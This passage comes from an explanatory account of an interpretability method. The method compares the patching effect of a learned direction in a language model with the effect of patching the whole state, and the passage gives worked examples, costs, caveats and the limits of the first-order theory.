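In every case, they also recommend measuring $e$ with attention frozen. For "cherished" in layer 10, the results are:

| Learned effect $e$ | Whole-state effect $G^*$ | Ratio $e/G^*$ | $e$ with attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 $T$ | 0.102 $T$ (0.093–0.110) | 8.5 (7.8–9.3) | 0.09 $T$ |

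Step 1 shows that the site contributes about a tenth of the total effect. In step 2, the interval for the ratio lies far above 1, so most of the 0.86 $T$ doesn't measure what the model normally does at this word. Step 3 doesn't apply because $G^*$ is clearly above zero. Freezing attention removes 89% of the learned effect, so most of it depends on changes in attention.

By contrast, at "sweet" in layer 8 of the same model, the learned effect is 0.53 $T$ and $G^*$ is 0.54 $T$. Their ratio is 0.97, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.04, so there is no sign that the learned effect exceeds $G^*$.

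The check requires at most five patched runs per test pair at each site, plus some runs on the training pairs to choose the other region. It needs no gradients and works for directions found by any method. Tanyel and Ayvaz provide a software library for it. Because the check compares measured effects, it remains useful where the linear theory is inaccurate.

The ratio of a direction's effect to the whole state's effect can't show whether the direction carries the intended concept, because a ratio above 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a direction to be wrong. In the three-unit network from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so its ratio is 1. The name-position direction in GPT-2's residual stream has a ratio of about 1.14 (140.7% against 123.6%), although several independent checks supported it.

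The comparison also assumes that the two inputs differ only in the target concept. In the earlier example, tense worked against gender, so patching gender alone correctly had twice the effect of patching everything, and it would be a mistake to attribute the excess to the loss. Tanyel and Ayvaz used pairs that differ only in number to rule out one such explanation for number agreement, but other datasets need their own test. Whole-state patching should fail on RAVEL's original pairs because it copies every attribute, so it isn't a suitable reference there.

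### Limits of the theory and the measurements

The formulas are first-order approximations, which work much better at the last state than in the middle of the network. In the middle, the predicted excess had an average rank correlation of only 0.62 with the measured excess. At 4,894 of the 18,221 sites, at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum. Freezing attention removed 85% of the effect at those sites, so the main cause seems to be attention's nonlinear response. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked their first-order theorems with Lean, a proof checker, but this doesn't make the approximation accurate for a real model.

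The evidence inside the network comes mainly from six small models and single directions. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters gave similar results on three grammatical tasks, too few for a statistical test. The whole-state reference patches only the last token of a region and combines at most two regions, so it can miss information that the model stores at earlier tokens or spreads over three or more regions.

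All of the models are base models, without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. The results also apply only to patching. Steering and ablation have no source run whose whole state could serve as a reference. A direction trained to suppress an unwanted behaviour might also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use for that behaviour, but testing this would require a different comparison.
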